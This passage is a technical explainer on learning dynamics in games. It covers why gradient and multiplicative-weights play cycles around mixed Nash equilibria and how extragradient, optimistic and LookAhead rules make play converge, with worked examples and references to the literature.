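# Anticipatory learning rules in games: when predicting the opponent's next update makes learning converge

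## Why do gradient and replicator learning cycle?

The theory of learning in games studies players who adjust their behaviour each round according to past payoffs, instead of computing an equilibrium in advance. A player may be a person, a firm, a biological population or a computer program. Under anticipatory learning rules, each player responds to its opponents' predicted next strategies instead of their current ones. Researchers study these rules because the simplest learning rules, under which each player moves towards whatever currently has a higher payoff, never settle in many games. Play circles the equilibrium or spirals away from it because of an elementary property of payoffs.

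### Games, equilibria and learning rules

A game in normal form has a set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A **mixed strategy** is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and it is **interior**, or completely mixed, if every action has positive probability. A **Nash equilibrium** is a strategy profile (one strategy per player) in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. It is strict if any player who did so would be worse off. In a **zero-sum** game, one player's gain is the other's loss; **general-sum** games don't have this restriction.

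In matching pennies, the standard small example, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 if the coins agree and loses 1 if they differ, and the mismatcher gets the opposite. In the only equilibrium, both players show heads half the time, and each earns the same from heads as from tails. This indifference holds at every interior equilibrium, since a player would drop any action that paid less than the others. A player's equilibrium probabilities are therefore the ones that make the opponent indifferent, so they depend on the opponent's payoffs and not on the player's own. In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Toonsi and Shamma (2026) ask why a player who does not know those payoffs would ever arrive at exactly those probabilities.

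The rules here are **uncoupled**, meaning that a player's update does not depend on the other players' payoff functions. Three such rules recur throughout. Impossibility theorems, covered later, show what uncoupled rules can never do.

Under **gradient descent-ascent (GDA)** every player takes a plain gradient step on its own payoff at the same moment, and the **step size** η sets how far it moves. Under the **replicator dynamics**, a continuous-time rule from evolutionary biology, the probability x_a of action a changes at the rate

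dx_a/dt = x_a (v_a − v̄),

where v_a is the payoff to action a against the opponents' current strategies and v̄ is the player's average payoff. The **multiplicative weights update (MWU)** is the discrete-time counterpart: the player multiplies each x_a by exp(ηv_a) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. For small η this changes x_a by ηx_a(v_a − v̄) plus terms of order η², which is how Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, in *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, recover the replicator equation as a limit. They also show how far the two can part. In a class of congestion games with just two actions, the replicator dynamics always converge, while MWU with a large enough step becomes unstable and, for almost all payoffs, chaotic.

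### Two cycles worked out

The cleanest cycle needs no probabilities at all. One player picks a real number x and wants f(x, y) = xy to be small; the other picks y and wants it to be large. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, because at any other point at least one player can do better by moving. With simultaneous gradient steps the new values are

x′ = x − ηy and y′ = y + ηx.

Squaring and adding gives

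x′² + y′² = x² − 2ηxy + η²y² + y² + 2ηxy + η²x² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

The cross terms cancel, so every step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η², wherever the players start. With η = 0.1 the factor is only 1.01, but after 1,000 steps the players are about 145 times as far from the equilibrium as when they began.

Smaller steps slow the spiral without reversing it. If the players use a step of 1/√t at round t, a common schedule, the factors 1 + 1/t multiply to T + 1 after T rounds, so the squared distance still grows without limit. If the steps shrink fast enough for their squares to have a finite sum, the distance stops growing at some finite radius, and the players then keep circling or come to rest away from the equilibrium. In the limit of infinitely small steps, dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x, so the distance stays constant and play moves in a circle. Bailey, Gidel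 and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, explain the outward spiral geometrically. The continuous path follows the circle, but each discrete step moves along the tangent and so ends outside it.

They also show that the order of moves matters. If the y-player waits to see x′ before updating, so that y′ = y + ηx′, then x² + y² − ηxy never changes. For η below 2, the level curves of this quantity are ellipses, and play stays on one of them, so it still cycles but no longer diverges.

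Matching pennies under the replicator dynamics behaves like the continuous circle, bent to fit inside a square. Let p be the matcher's probability of heads and q the mismatcher's. Heads earns the matcher 2q − 1, tails earns 1 − 2q, and the average is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so the replicator equation becomes

dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)(2q − 1) and dq/dt = −2q(1 − q)(2p − 1).

Now take H = p(1 − p)q(1 − q) and differentiate its logarithm:

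d(ln H)/dt = (1 − 2p)·2(2q − 1) − (1 − 2q)·2(2p − 1) = 0.

H therefore keeps its initial value. It reaches its maximum, 1/16, only at the equilibrium, so play that starts anywhere else never gets there. Suppose the players start at p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, where H = 0.04. The matcher is playing heads more than half the time, so the mismatcher shifts towards tails. Once q falls below one half, the matcher also shifts towards tails, and p falls to 0.2 before rising again. The orbit is a closed curve, and p swings between 0.2 and 0.8 for ever.

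### Why an interior equilibrium does not attract

These two games are not special. A player's expected payoff is the average of its actions' payoffs, weighted by their probabilities, so it is linear in the player's own mixed strategy. The player follows the gradient of this payoff, which therefore depends on the opponents' strategies but not on the player's own.

Near an interior equilibrium, the linear system dw/dt = Jw approximates the learning dynamics, where w lists every player's deviation from equilibrium and J is the matrix of partial derivatives. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2023) gives this matrix for gradient play. Its diagonal blocks, which hold the effect of each player's deviation on that player's own motion, are all zero. The same is true of the replicator dynamics. Their speed factor depends on a player's own strategy,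 but it multiplies payoff differences, which are zero at an interior equilibrium because each player is indifferent among their strategies.

The trace of J, the sum of its diagonal entries, is therefore zero. The trace also equals the sum of the eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues cannot all have negative real parts. An equilibrium is locally exponentially stable, meaning that play from every nearby start converges to it exponentially fast, only if all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, so no interior equilibrium is locally exponentially stable.

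Near a completely mixed equilibrium, play can either rotate or move away. In matching pennies, where p and q are the players' probabilities of showing heads, the linearised equations are dp/dt = q − ½ and dq/dt = −(p − ½). Their eigenvalues are i and −i, so play rotates. If both players want the coins to agree, the minus sign disappears and the eigenvalues become 1 and −1. A small shared lean towards heads then grows until both players always show heads, which is a strict equilibrium. Toonsi and Shamma call gradient play "always unstable" at a completely mixed equilibrium because the trace is zero. That is slightly too strong in continuous time, where play can rotate around the equilibrium without moving towards or away from it.

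In discrete time, a simultaneous gradient step turns each eigenvalue λ of J into 1 + ηλ. The eigenvalues of J sum to zero, so at least one has a real part of zero or more. If J is invertible, that eigenvalue is nonzero, so |1 + ηλ| exceeds 1 and the step pushes play outwards in some direction, however small η is. For λ = i, |1 + ηλ|² is 1 + η², the factor from the xy game.

Crawford (1974), in *Learning the Optimal Strategy in a Zero-Sum Game*, considered players who do not know the payoff matrix but can record past play, and showed that a wide class of plausible learning mechanisms is locally unstable in almost all two-person zero-sum games with mixed solutions. Crawford (1985), in *Learning behavior and mixed-strategy Nash equilibria*, gave the general result. As Echenique and Edlin (2004) state it in *Mixed equilibria are unstable in games of strategic complements*, mixed equilibria are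 unstable in all finite games under a class of gradient dynamics. According to Krishna and Sjöström (1995), in *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play*, the players in that class have a finite memory and adjust their mixed strategies according to how much better or worse each pure strategy would have done than the mixture against recent play. So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, list the 1985 paper among several that rely on the zero trace, and add that for several standard classes of learning dynamics the equilibria that attract play from all nearby starts are exactly the strict ones.

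Echenique and Edlin also point out that Crawford's theorem depends on indifference. In 1973 John Harsanyi had proposed a different reading of mixed equilibria, in which each player receives a small private random bonus for each action. One action is then almost always strictly best, and the mixture describes only how often the bonuses make each action best. Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps showed in 1993 that some of the equilibria Crawford had found unstable become stable once purified in this way. A related rule, smooth fictitious play, shows why. It moves a player's strategy towards a smoothed best reply β and away from its current value: dx/dt = β − x. The term −x puts negative numbers on the diagonal of J, so the zero-trace argument no longer applies. However, play now settles at an equilibrium of the perturbed game, which in general is only near the original one.

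### Converging averages, cycling play

For a long time theorists nonetheless described plain learning in zero-sum games as convergent, because they were measuring the **time average**, which is the mean of all the strategies played up to time T, rather than the **last iterate**, which is the pair of strategies played at T. A player's **regret** is how much higher its total payoff would have been with its best fixed strategy in hindsight. A learning rule has no regret if its regret divided by the length of play falls to zero or below, whatever the opponents do.

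In a two-player zero-sum game, low regret pushes the players' time-averaged strategies towards equilibrium. Let x̄ and ȳ be the time-averaged strategies of players 1 and 2, and suppose each player's average regret is at most ε. Then the best reply to ȳ would earn player 1 at most ε more per round than it actually received, and the best reply to x̄ would leave player 1 with at most ε less. Adding these two bounds shows that neither player can gain more than 2ε by deviating from (x̄, ȳ). The proof doesn't use the strategies played in any particular round.

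In *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) study a family of continuous-time rules called follow-the-regularised-leader. Each player keeps a running score of what every action would have earned and plays the mixture that maximises total score minus a convex penalty. An entropy penalty yields the replicator dynamics, and a quadratic penalty yields a projected form of gradient play. Every rule in the family has average regret of at most Ω/t, where Ω is the range of the penalty. For replicator learning with two actions, Ω is ln 2, about 0.69, so by time 100 in matching pennies, neither player could gain more than 0.014 by deviating from the time-averaged strategies.

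Play itself returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often, along almost every trajectory in any two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium. The proof first shows that the differences between a player's scores change at a rate that depends only on the opponents. The flow in the space of score differences therefore preserves volume, so a ball of starting points can never shrink to a single point. This step does not use the zero-sum assumption, so it also rules out an attracting interior equilibrium in general-sum games. Second, in zero-sum games a certain function of the scores stays constant along every path and keeps the path bounded; in matching pennies it reduces to a function of H. Henri Poincaré's recurrence theorem of 1890 then implies that almost every trajectory keeps returning near its start. If the game has no interior equilibrium, play approaches the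 smallest face of the strategy space that contains all the equilibria and cycles there, and it can converge only when the sole equilibrium is pure.

Matching pennies shows how play can cycle while its time averages equal the equilibrium. The replicator equation implies that the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)) change at the rate 2(2q − 1). Over one full orbit p returns to its starting value, so these changes add up to zero and the average of q is exactly one half, its equilibrium value.

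Discrete steps push play away from equilibrium, as in the xy game. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that MWU moves away from interior equilibria and towards the boundary of the strategy space, where some actions have almost no probability left. The tangent picture explains this too. In matching pennies, −ln H is a strictly convex function of the log-odds of p and q, and each MWU step runs along the tangent to its level curve. Such a step always raises −ln H, so H falls, and a smaller H means play closer to the boundary. Bailey and Piliouras found the same drift when the players use different or decreasing step sizes, when they use other rules from the regularised-leader family, and in networks of zero-sum games. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, showed that play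 converges to the boundary for any constant step size. Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021), in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that strategies also diverge from the set of equilibria when the players draw actions at random and learn from the resulting payoffs.

Cycling matters when a learner has to act on its current strategy. In the orbit above, a matcher who stops learning at p = 0.8 and keeps playing that mixture loses 0.6 a round on average to an opponent who always shows tails, even though the matcher's long-run average strategy was one half. Someone who only wants to compute an equilibrium of a small zero-sum game can ignore the cycling, run MWU with shrinking steps and store the averages. Averaging can also be impractical. In a generative adversarial network, where one neural network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real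 ones, averaging the weights of successive networks does not in general average their behaviour, because outputs are not linear in weights.

Outside zero-sum games the averages are much less useful, because low regret guarantees only that the observed frequencies of joint play approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are distributions over action profiles from which no player would gain by committing beforehand to a single action. Mertikopoulos and colleagues point to an example by Yannick Viossat and Andriy Zapechelnyuk in which such a distribution puts all its weight on strictly dominated strategies, ones that always do worse than some alternative. Convergence of the last iterate therefore matters even more in general-sum games. It requires steps that turn inwards from the tangent, which extragradient and optimistic updates take.

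## How does predicting the opponent's next update stop the cycling?

Under GDA, x and y update at the same time, so each player responds to its opponent's old strategy. Under an anticipatory rule, each player instead uses an estimate of the opponent's next strategy, or of the gradient that strategy will produce. The rules differ in how they obtain this estimate, and therefore in what a player has to know.

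### The rules and what they require

Suppose one player chooses x to minimize f(x, y) and the other chooses y to maximize it. Let z = (x, y) and F(z) = (∂f/∂x, −∂f/∂y), so each block of F is the gradient of one player's cost with respect to that player's own variable. F is defined the same way, with one block per player, in games with more players or general-sum payoffs.

| Rule | Update | What a player needs |
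|---|---|---|
| GDA | z(t+1) = z(t) − ηF(z(t)) | its own current gradient |
| Proximal point | z(t+1) = z(t) − ηF(z(t+1)) | its own gradient at the joint next strategies |
| Extragradient | w = z(t) − ηF(z(t)), then z(t+1) = z(t) − ηF(w) | its own gradient at z(t) and again at the trial point w |
| Optimistic (OGDA) | z(t+1) = z(t) − 2ηF(z(t)) + ηF(z(t−1)) | its own last two gradients |
| LookAhead | x(t+1) = x(t) − η ∂f/∂x(x(t), ŷ), where ŷ = y(t) + α ∂f/∂y(x(t), y(t)) | its own payoff function, the opponent's payoff function and the opponent's strategy |
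| Derivative action | dx/dt = −∂f/∂x(x, y + γ dy/dt) | its own payoff function, the opponent's strategy and that strategy's rate of change |

The last two rows show the x-player's update; the y-player's is the mirror image.

In the proximal point rule, the next strategies appear on both sides of the equation, so neither player can compute a step alone. Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019), in *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods*, trace the rule to work by B. Martinet in 1970 and R. T. Rockafellar in 1976. They also write each step as a small game in which the players find the equilibrium of f with a quadratic penalty on each player for moving far from its current strategy. Solving a new game at every step usually takes too much computation, so the rule serves mainly as an ideal to which other rules are compared.

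The extragradient method came out of Soviet work on optimization. In *The Extragradient Method for Finding Saddle Points and Other Problems*, Korpelevich (1976) observed that, except in degenerate cases, the gradient method never converges on bilinear games at any step length. She proposed taking a trial step along the gradient, then going back to the original point and taking the real step with the gradient measured at the trial point. According to the survey *Sublinear Convergence Rates of Extragradient-Type Methods* (2023), A. S. Antipin proposed the method at about the same time.

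A linear programme can be treated as a game between a producer choosing quantities and a market setting prices on scarce resources. Korpelevich credits a 1963 paper by Boris Polyak with the suggestion that using extrapolated prices in place of current ones would steady the process. The trial step helps when an opponent is also updating, but she noted that extragradient has no advantage in ordinary minimisation, where the plain gradient method converges with steps up to twice as long.

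Each extragradient round costs two gradient measurements, and the players must take their trial steps together. Popov (1980), in *A modification of the Arrow–Hurwicz method for search of saddle points*, removed the second measurement by reusing an old gradient for the trial step. *Frequency-Domain Representation of First-Order Methods* (2021) gives the update in two lines:

w(t) = z(t) − ηF(w(t−1)) and z(t+1) = z(t) − ηF(w(t)).

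A little algebra turns this into the optimistic rule. The next trial point is w(t+1) = z(t+1) − ηF(w(t)) = z(t) − 2ηF(w(t)), and the first line gives z(t) = w(t) + ηF(w(t−1)). Hence

w(t+1) = w(t) − 2ηF(w(t)) + ηF(w(t−1)).

The trial points of Popov's method therefore follow OGDA exactly, unless a projection has to bring a strategy back into its allowed set. In that case the substitution fails and the two methods produce different points. *On the convergence of single-call stochastic extra-gradient methods* (2019) lists Popov's method as past extra-gradient, also known as extrapolation from the past, alongside two other variants that avoid the second measurement, the reflected gradient and optimistic gradient methods.

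Online learning theory arrived at the same update from another direction. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2013), in *Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences*, studied a learner that guesses its next gradient before it acts. If the guess is m(t) and the true gradient turns out to be g(t), the learner's total regret is at most

R²/η + (η/2) Σ ‖g(t) − m(t)‖²,

where R measures the size of the strategy set. The bound holds whatever the opponents do, and the second term shrinks as the guesses improve. If m(t) is the previous gradient, the method is the optimistic one. If m(t) is the gradient at the learner's current base point, it becomes Mirror Prox, the generalisation of extragradient discussed below. Rakhlin and Sridharan chose the previous gradient for games because a player can then remain ignorant of the payoff matrix and even of how many actions the opponent has. Mirror Prox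 applied directly does not keep the players separate in this way.

An optimistic player thus predicts its own next gradient, and its opponents' play only indirectly. In a two-player normal-form game, extrapolating the gradient is the same as extrapolating the opponent's strategy. A player's gradient is linear in that strategy, so 2F(z(t)) − F(z(t−1)) equals F(2z(t) − z(t−1)), the gradient against an opponent who repeats its latest change. The survey *Sublinear Convergence Rates of Extragradient-Type Methods* lists strategy extrapolation as a separate rule, the reflected gradient method. With three or more players the two rules differ, because payoffs contain products of several opponents' probabilities.

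LookAhead, or policy prediction, forecasts the opponent's update from a model of the opponent. The x-player uses the y-player's payoff function to compute the y-player's next gradient step, then responds to the result as if it were fixed. LOLA, covered in later sections, also takes into account how x would change that step. Of the rules a player can carry out, only LookAhead needs the opponent's payoffs. Derivative action is uncoupled, because the player only has to watch how the opponent's strategy is changing. Reinhard Selten and John Conlisk brought this kind of anticipation into economic models of games in the early 1990s.

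### The game f = xy under every rule

In this game F(x, y) = (y, −x). Treating the pair (x, y) as the complex number x + iy shortens the algebra. Subtracting ηF then adds iη times the current position. Each step of GDA, proximal point, extragradient or LookAhead multiplies the position by a fixed complex number, whose absolute value is the factor by which the distance from the equilibrium changes.

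As in the last section, GDA multiplies the position by 1 + iη, which has absolute value √(1 + η²). A proximal point step satisfies z′ = z + iηz′, so it multiplies the position by 1/(1 − iη). The absolute value of this multiplier is 1/√(1 + η²), the reciprocal of GDA's, so it is below one for every positive η.

Extragradient first moves to (1 + iη)z and then takes the real step with the gradient found there. Its multiplier is 1 + iη(1 + iη) = 1 − η² + iη, and the squared absolute value is

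(1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴.

This factor is below one exactly when η < 1. Korpelevich's general condition is η < 1/L, where L bounds how fast the gradient can change, and the two conditions match because L is 1 in this game. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) contains the same formula and compares it with the proximal point factor, whose series expansion begins with the same terms, 1 − η² + η⁴.

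Under LookAhead, the x-player expects y + αx and the y-player expects x − αy. The updates are

x′ = x − η(y + αx) and y′ = y + η(x − αy),

so the multiplier is 1 − ηα + iη. When the forecast length α equals η, this is the extragradient multiplier. The two rules agree in every normal-form game as long as strategies stay away from the boundary, because a player's gradient there does not depend on its own strategy. They differ if f is curved in x, since the extragradient trial step moves the player's own strategy as well as the opponent's.

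The optimistic rule depends on two past positions. Looking for solutions that are multiplied by the same number λ at every step gives

λ² − (1 + 2iη)λ + iη = 0, with roots λ = ½(1 + 2iη ± √(1 − 4η²)).

For η below ½, the larger root has absolute value √(½(1 + √(1 − 4η²))), and the other root's contribution dies out quickly. *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games* (de Montbrun and Renault, 2022) derived this factor for general bilinear games and showed that no smaller one is possible. Both roots have absolute value below 1 when η < 1/√3, about 0.577. For f = xᵀAy with a square invertible A, *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games* (Anagnostides and Penna, 2020) proved that the limit on η is exactly 1/(√3‖A‖), where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector.

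At η = 0.1 the rules compare as follows. The third column applies the per-step factor 500 times to a starting distance of 1.

| Rule | Distance factor per step | Distance after 500 steps | Steps that contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDA | 1.00499 | about 12 | none |
| Proximal point | 0.99504 | 0.083 | every η > 0 |
| Extragradient, and LookAhead with α = η | 0.99504 | 0.083 | η < 1 |
| Optimistic | 0.99494 (long run) | 0.079 | η < 1/√3 |

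The optimistic rule takes a few steps to bring the distance below its starting value. If play starts at (1, 0) with no past gradient to use, the first step is a plain gradient step and the distance rises to 1.0050. The next two steps lower it to 1.0002 and then 0.9950. The rule also takes less computation than the table suggests, because an optimistic step uses one new gradient and an extragradient step uses two. With 500 gradients for each rule, extragradient has taken 250 steps and its distance is still 0.29.

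The rules differ more at larger step sizes. Extragradient converges fastest at η = 1/√2, where each step multiplies the distance to equilibrium by 0.87. The optimistic rule converges fastest at η = ½, where each step multiplies the distance by 0.71 in the long run. The proximal point rule is slightly slower than the optimistic rule at any equal step size up to ½, but it converges at every step size. At η = 10, each step divides the distance by about ten.

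When a game mixes strong and weak interactions, the strong one limits the step size, and the weak one then determines how fast the players converge. Take f = x₁y₁ + 0.1x₂y₂ and the optimistic rule with η = ½. The first pair of strategies reaches equilibrium almost at once. The second pair's distance from equilibrium is multiplied by about 0.99875 at each step, so a distance of 1 is still about 0.53 after 500 steps.

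Anagnostides and Penna also found that the optimistic rule converges when η is negative, provided its absolute value is within the same limit. Each player then moves against its own interest. This makes sense because reversing both players' directions gives the game in which the x player wants xy large and the y player wants it small, which has the same equilibrium. The result shows that convergence on this example comes from the geometry of the update, so convergence alone is not evidence that the players are learning to earn more.

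### How a forecast damps the rotation

Start again from (1, 0) with η = 0.1. Under GDA, the x-player's gradient is y = 0, so x stays at 1 while y rises to 0.1, and the new point (1, 0.1) is outside the circle. If both players instead use a forecast of length 0.1, the x-player predicts that y will be 0.1 and lowers x to 0.99. The y-player predicts that x will stay at 1 and again raises y to 0.1. The new point (0.99, 0.1) is inside the circle.

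The forecast brings x back because the y-player is raising y in response to x. The forecast of y contains the term αx, so the x-player partly reacts to its own position when it reacts to the forecast. In the LookAhead equations, this adds −ηαx to the x-player's update and −ηαy to the y-player's. These own-strategy terms were missing in the previous section, which made the trace zero and ruled out an attracting interior equilibrium. An optimistic x-player gets the same term without modeling its opponent, because the last change in its gradient came from the y-player's last move, which depended on where x was.

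In this game, the gradient arrow at every point is perpendicular to the line back to the equilibrium, so play rotates around it. A little further round the circle, the arrow has turned slightly. If the players follow that later arrow from their present position, they move partly round the circle and partly inwards. The inward part comes from applying a quarter turn twice, which gives a half turn (i² = −1) and so points straight back to the centre.

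The squared LookAhead factor shows how much forecasting is enough:

(1 − ηα)² + η² = 1 + η² − 2ηα + η²α².

The term η² is the overshoot of the discrete step, and −2ηα is the pull of the forecast. For small steps, the pull outweighs the overshoot once α is a little more than half of η. With α = η, the pull is twice the overshoot, which leaves a net change of about −η², so the contraction in the table almost exactly mirrors the expansion of GDA. A longer forecast damps the cycling more. At η = 0.1 and α = 1, the distance factor is 0.906, although each player expects a move ten times as large as the opponent would make under GDA. In this game, a forecast can therefore stop the cycling without being accurate, as long as it has the right direction and is long enough.

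When only one player anticipates, the pull is half as strong as when both do. If only the x-player looks ahead, with α = η, the pull cancels the overshoot and play stays on a closed curve. The alternating rule that Bailey and colleagues analysed is the mirror image of this case. The player who moves second responds to the other's actual next strategy, which is a perfect forecast of length η, and play cycles without diverging.

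Continuous time has no overshoot, so any forecast damps the motion. With derivative action on both sides,

dx/dt = −(y + γ dy/dt) and dy/dt = x + γ dx/dt.

Each player's rate of change depends on the other's, and solving the pair together gives

dx/dt = −(y + γx)/(1 + γ²) and dy/dt = (x − γy)/(1 + γ²).

The distance from equilibrium decays at the rate γ/(1 + γ²), while play rotates at the rate 1/(1 + γ²). A full turn therefore multiplies the distance by e^(−2πγ), which is 0.53 for γ = 0.1 and 0.04 for γ = 0.5. The decay rate is highest at γ = 1, because longer forecasts slow the whole motion. If only the x-player uses derivative action, y obeys d²y/dt² + γ dy/dt + y = 0, the equation of a spring with friction. Plain gradient play gives the same equation without the friction term.

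### Extragradient and optimism as approximate proximal steps

By Pythagoras' theorem, the proximal point rule always moves play closer to the equilibrium in this game. A GDA step is perpendicular to the radius at the old point, so the new distance from the equilibrium is the hypotenuse of a right triangle and is longer than the old distance. A proximal step is a tangent step run backwards, so it is perpendicular to the radius at the new point. The old distance is then the hypotenuse, and the new distance is shorter.

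The implicit update needs F(z(t+1)), which nobody can observe in advance. GDA uses F(z(t)) instead. Extragradient uses the gradient at the point where GDA would land. The optimistic rule extrapolates from the latest change in the gradient, using F(z(t)) + [F(z(t)) − F(z(t−1))]. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) also describes optimistic and extragradient methods as attempts to predict the next gradient.

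In *Prox-Method with Rate of Convergence O(1/T) for Variational Inequalities* (2004), Nemirovski called the proximal method "conceptual" because each step poses a non-trivial problem. He approximated the solution by starting with a guess w for the next point, computing z(t) − ηF(w), and repeating with the result as the new guess. With η at most 1/(√2L), each round shrinks the error by a factor of at least √2. Nemirovski proved that two rounds are enough to keep the proximal method's guarantee for time-averaged play. With Euclidean distance, those two rounds are the two steps of extragradient, which Mirror Prox generalizes to other measures of distance.

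For f = xy the successive guesses are z, then (1 + iη)z, which is the GDA step, then (1 + iη − η²)z, which is the extragradient step. They are the partial sums of the geometric series

1/(1 − iη) = 1 + iη − η² − iη³ + …

The term iη moves play along the tangent, and −η² is the first term that pulls it towards the centre. GDA's multiplier includes iη but not −η². At η = 0.1 it differs from the proximal multiplier by about 0.01, while the extragradient and optimistic multipliers differ from the proximal one by about 0.001.

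Mokhtari and colleagues proved that for any smooth f, convex-concave or not, a single extragradient or optimistic step lands within an error smaller than order η² of the proximal step. They then used this closeness to prove convergence in bilinear games and in games with enough curvature. They also let the weight on the gradient's latest change differ from η, writing

z(t+1) = z(t) − ηF(z(t)) − β[F(z(t)) − F(z(t−1))],

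and proved convergence in bilinear games for β slightly below η. For xy the small-step calculation is more generous: the rule contracts once β exceeds roughly half of η, the same threshold as for LookAhead.

The approximation explains convergence only in games where the proximal method converges. When f is neither convex in x nor concave in y, a step close to the proximal one may not move the players towards a useful solution.

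### Optimistic rules for probabilities

A mixed strategy has to remain a probability distribution, and multiplicative weights take care of this by construction. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, write the optimistic version (OMWU) as

x_a(t+1) ∝ x_a(t) exp(2ηv_a(t) − ηv_a(t−1)),

where v_a(t) is the payoff to action a in round t and the sign ∝ means that the player rescales the results to add up to one. If these exponents are added up over time, all earlier payoffs count once and the latest counts twice. The second copy stands in for the payoff of the round to come.

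The same change turns any follow-the-regularised-leader rule into an optimistic one (OFTRL). The penalty stays as it was, and only the player's running score S of its actions changes. The plain rule and the optimistic rule update it by

S(t+1) = S(t) + ηv(t) and S(t+1) = S(t) + 2ηv(t) − ηv(t−1).

An entropy penalty gives OMWU, and a quadratic penalty on strategies that can take any real value gives OGDA. Lazarsfeld and colleagues also consider the extragradient form, in which the player computes a trial score from the current payoffs, finds the corresponding mixture, and updates the original score with the payoffs it encounters when playing that mixture.

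In matching pennies the link with xy is direct. Let u and w be the log-odds of heads for the matcher and the mismatcher. Near the equilibrium, heads pays the matcher about w more than tails, and pays the mismatcher about u less. The OMWU updates become

u(t+1) ≈ u(t) + 2ηw(t) − ηw(t−1) and w(t+1) ≈ w(t) − 2ηu(t) + ηu(t−1),

which are the optimistic updates for xy with the direction of rotation reversed. With η = 0.1, play close to the equilibrium therefore approaches it by the same factor of 0.99494 a step, and neither player needs to know what the other is paid.

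Further from equilibrium, the quantity H = p(1 − p)q(1 − q) from the last section replaces distance as the measure of progress. Lazarsfeld and colleagues use an energy that in matching pennies equals −½ ln H, up to a constant. In harmonic games, a class that includes every two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, continuous-time play keeps this energy constant, a plain discrete step cannot lower it, and a proximal step cannot raise it. They proved that if the steps are small enough, the optimistic and extragradient rules stay so close to the proximal rule that the energy falls at every step after the first, until play reaches equilibrium.

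Prediction stops the cycling only if there is a rotation to damp. If both players want their coins to agree, the linearised dynamics have eigenvalues 1 and −1 instead of i and −i. Along the unstable direction, where both lean towards the same side, each player correctly predicts that the other will lean further and so leans further too. LookAhead then multiplies the deviation from the mixed equilibrium by 1 + η(1 + α) per step, compared with 1 + η for GDA, so play moves away faster.

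## Which mixed equilibria can anticipation stabilise?

Near the mixed equilibrium, play only rotates in matching pennies and moves away without rotating in the coordination game, so the effect of a forecast is easy to work out. In games with more actions, play often rotates and moves away at the same time, and it is less obvious whether a forecast will stabilise the equilibrium. Selten and Conlisk took up this question after Crawford's instability theorem.

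### Selten's and Conlisk's models

Selten (1991), in *Anticipatory Learning in Two-Person Games*, models two large populations, one for each role in a two-player game. Individuals play against changing opponents from the other population, and everyone in a population uses the same mixed strategy. Everyone knows both payoff matrices and learns each period's strategies in the next period.

In a preliminary version of the model, people raise or lower the probability of each action according to how well it would have done against the other population's last strategy. The process can rest only at equilibria, but the mixed equilibria are not locally stable. In the anticipatory version, people first use the preliminary model to predict the other population's next strategy, and then react to that prediction. This is LookAhead with a forecast one step long (α = η). They do not foresee that the other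 population is anticipating too. They also have no reason to steer the other population's learning, because the populations are large and one person's choices hardly affect what the other side observes.

Conlisk (1993), in *Adaptation in games*, offered two solutions to the Crawford puzzle. Cloud, Wang and Kerr, in *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*, describe one of his rules as an extrapolation process. Each player extends the change in the opponent's strategy over the last two periods in a straight line and responds to the predicted strategy. According to Arslan and Shamma, in *Feedback Control for Learning in Games*, Conlisk applied forecasts of this kind to two-player zero-sum games played in rounds.

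Selten's players need the opponents' payoff matrix, as in any form of LookAhead, whereas Conlisk's need only a record of past play.

### The eigenvalue criterion

Let u and v be the two players' deviations from an interior equilibrium. Near the equilibrium, gradient play follows

du/dt = Av and dv/dt = Bu.

The matrix A describes how a change in player 2's strategy shifts the relative payoffs of player 1's actions, and B does the same with the roles exchanged. Selten splits payoffs into row effects, column effects and interaction effects, as in a two-way analysis of variance. Only the interaction effects enter A and B. They are what remains after subtracting the parts of a payoff that depend on one player's action alone. Adding a constant to a whole row or column can move the equilibrium, but it doesn't change A, B or the equilibrium's stability.

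Differentiating the first equation gives d²u/dt² = ABu. Each eigenvalue ν of AB therefore gives gradient play two eigenvalues, μ = √ν and μ = −√ν. If μ = a + ib, then a is the rate at which that part of the deviation grows, and b is the speed at which it rotates.

A LookAhead step multiplies the part of the deviation that belongs to μ by 1 + ημ + ηαμ². With α = η, the squared absolute value of this multiplier is

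1 + 2ηa + η²(3a² − b²) + terms of order η³ and higher.

When η is small, the sign of a determines whether play moves towards the equilibrium or away from it. The eigenvalues come in pairs μ and −μ, so if a is nonzero, one of the pair has a positive real part and play leaves the equilibrium along that direction. The forecast can therefore stabilise the equilibrium only if every a is zero, in which case the expression begins 1 − η²b² and every part of the deviation shrinks. An eigenvalue μ is purely imaginary exactly when ν = μ² is real and negative, so short forecasts with small steps stabilise an interior equilibrium if and only if **all the eigenvalues of AB are real and negative**. Selten's criterion, which is necessary and sufficient for small enough adjustment speeds, likewise requires the eigenvalues of a matrix derived from both players' payoffs to be negative.

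Selten lists three kinds of game that pass:

- 2×2 games with no pure equilibrium. Here AB is a single number, and it is negative because one player gains from matching where the other gains from mismatching.
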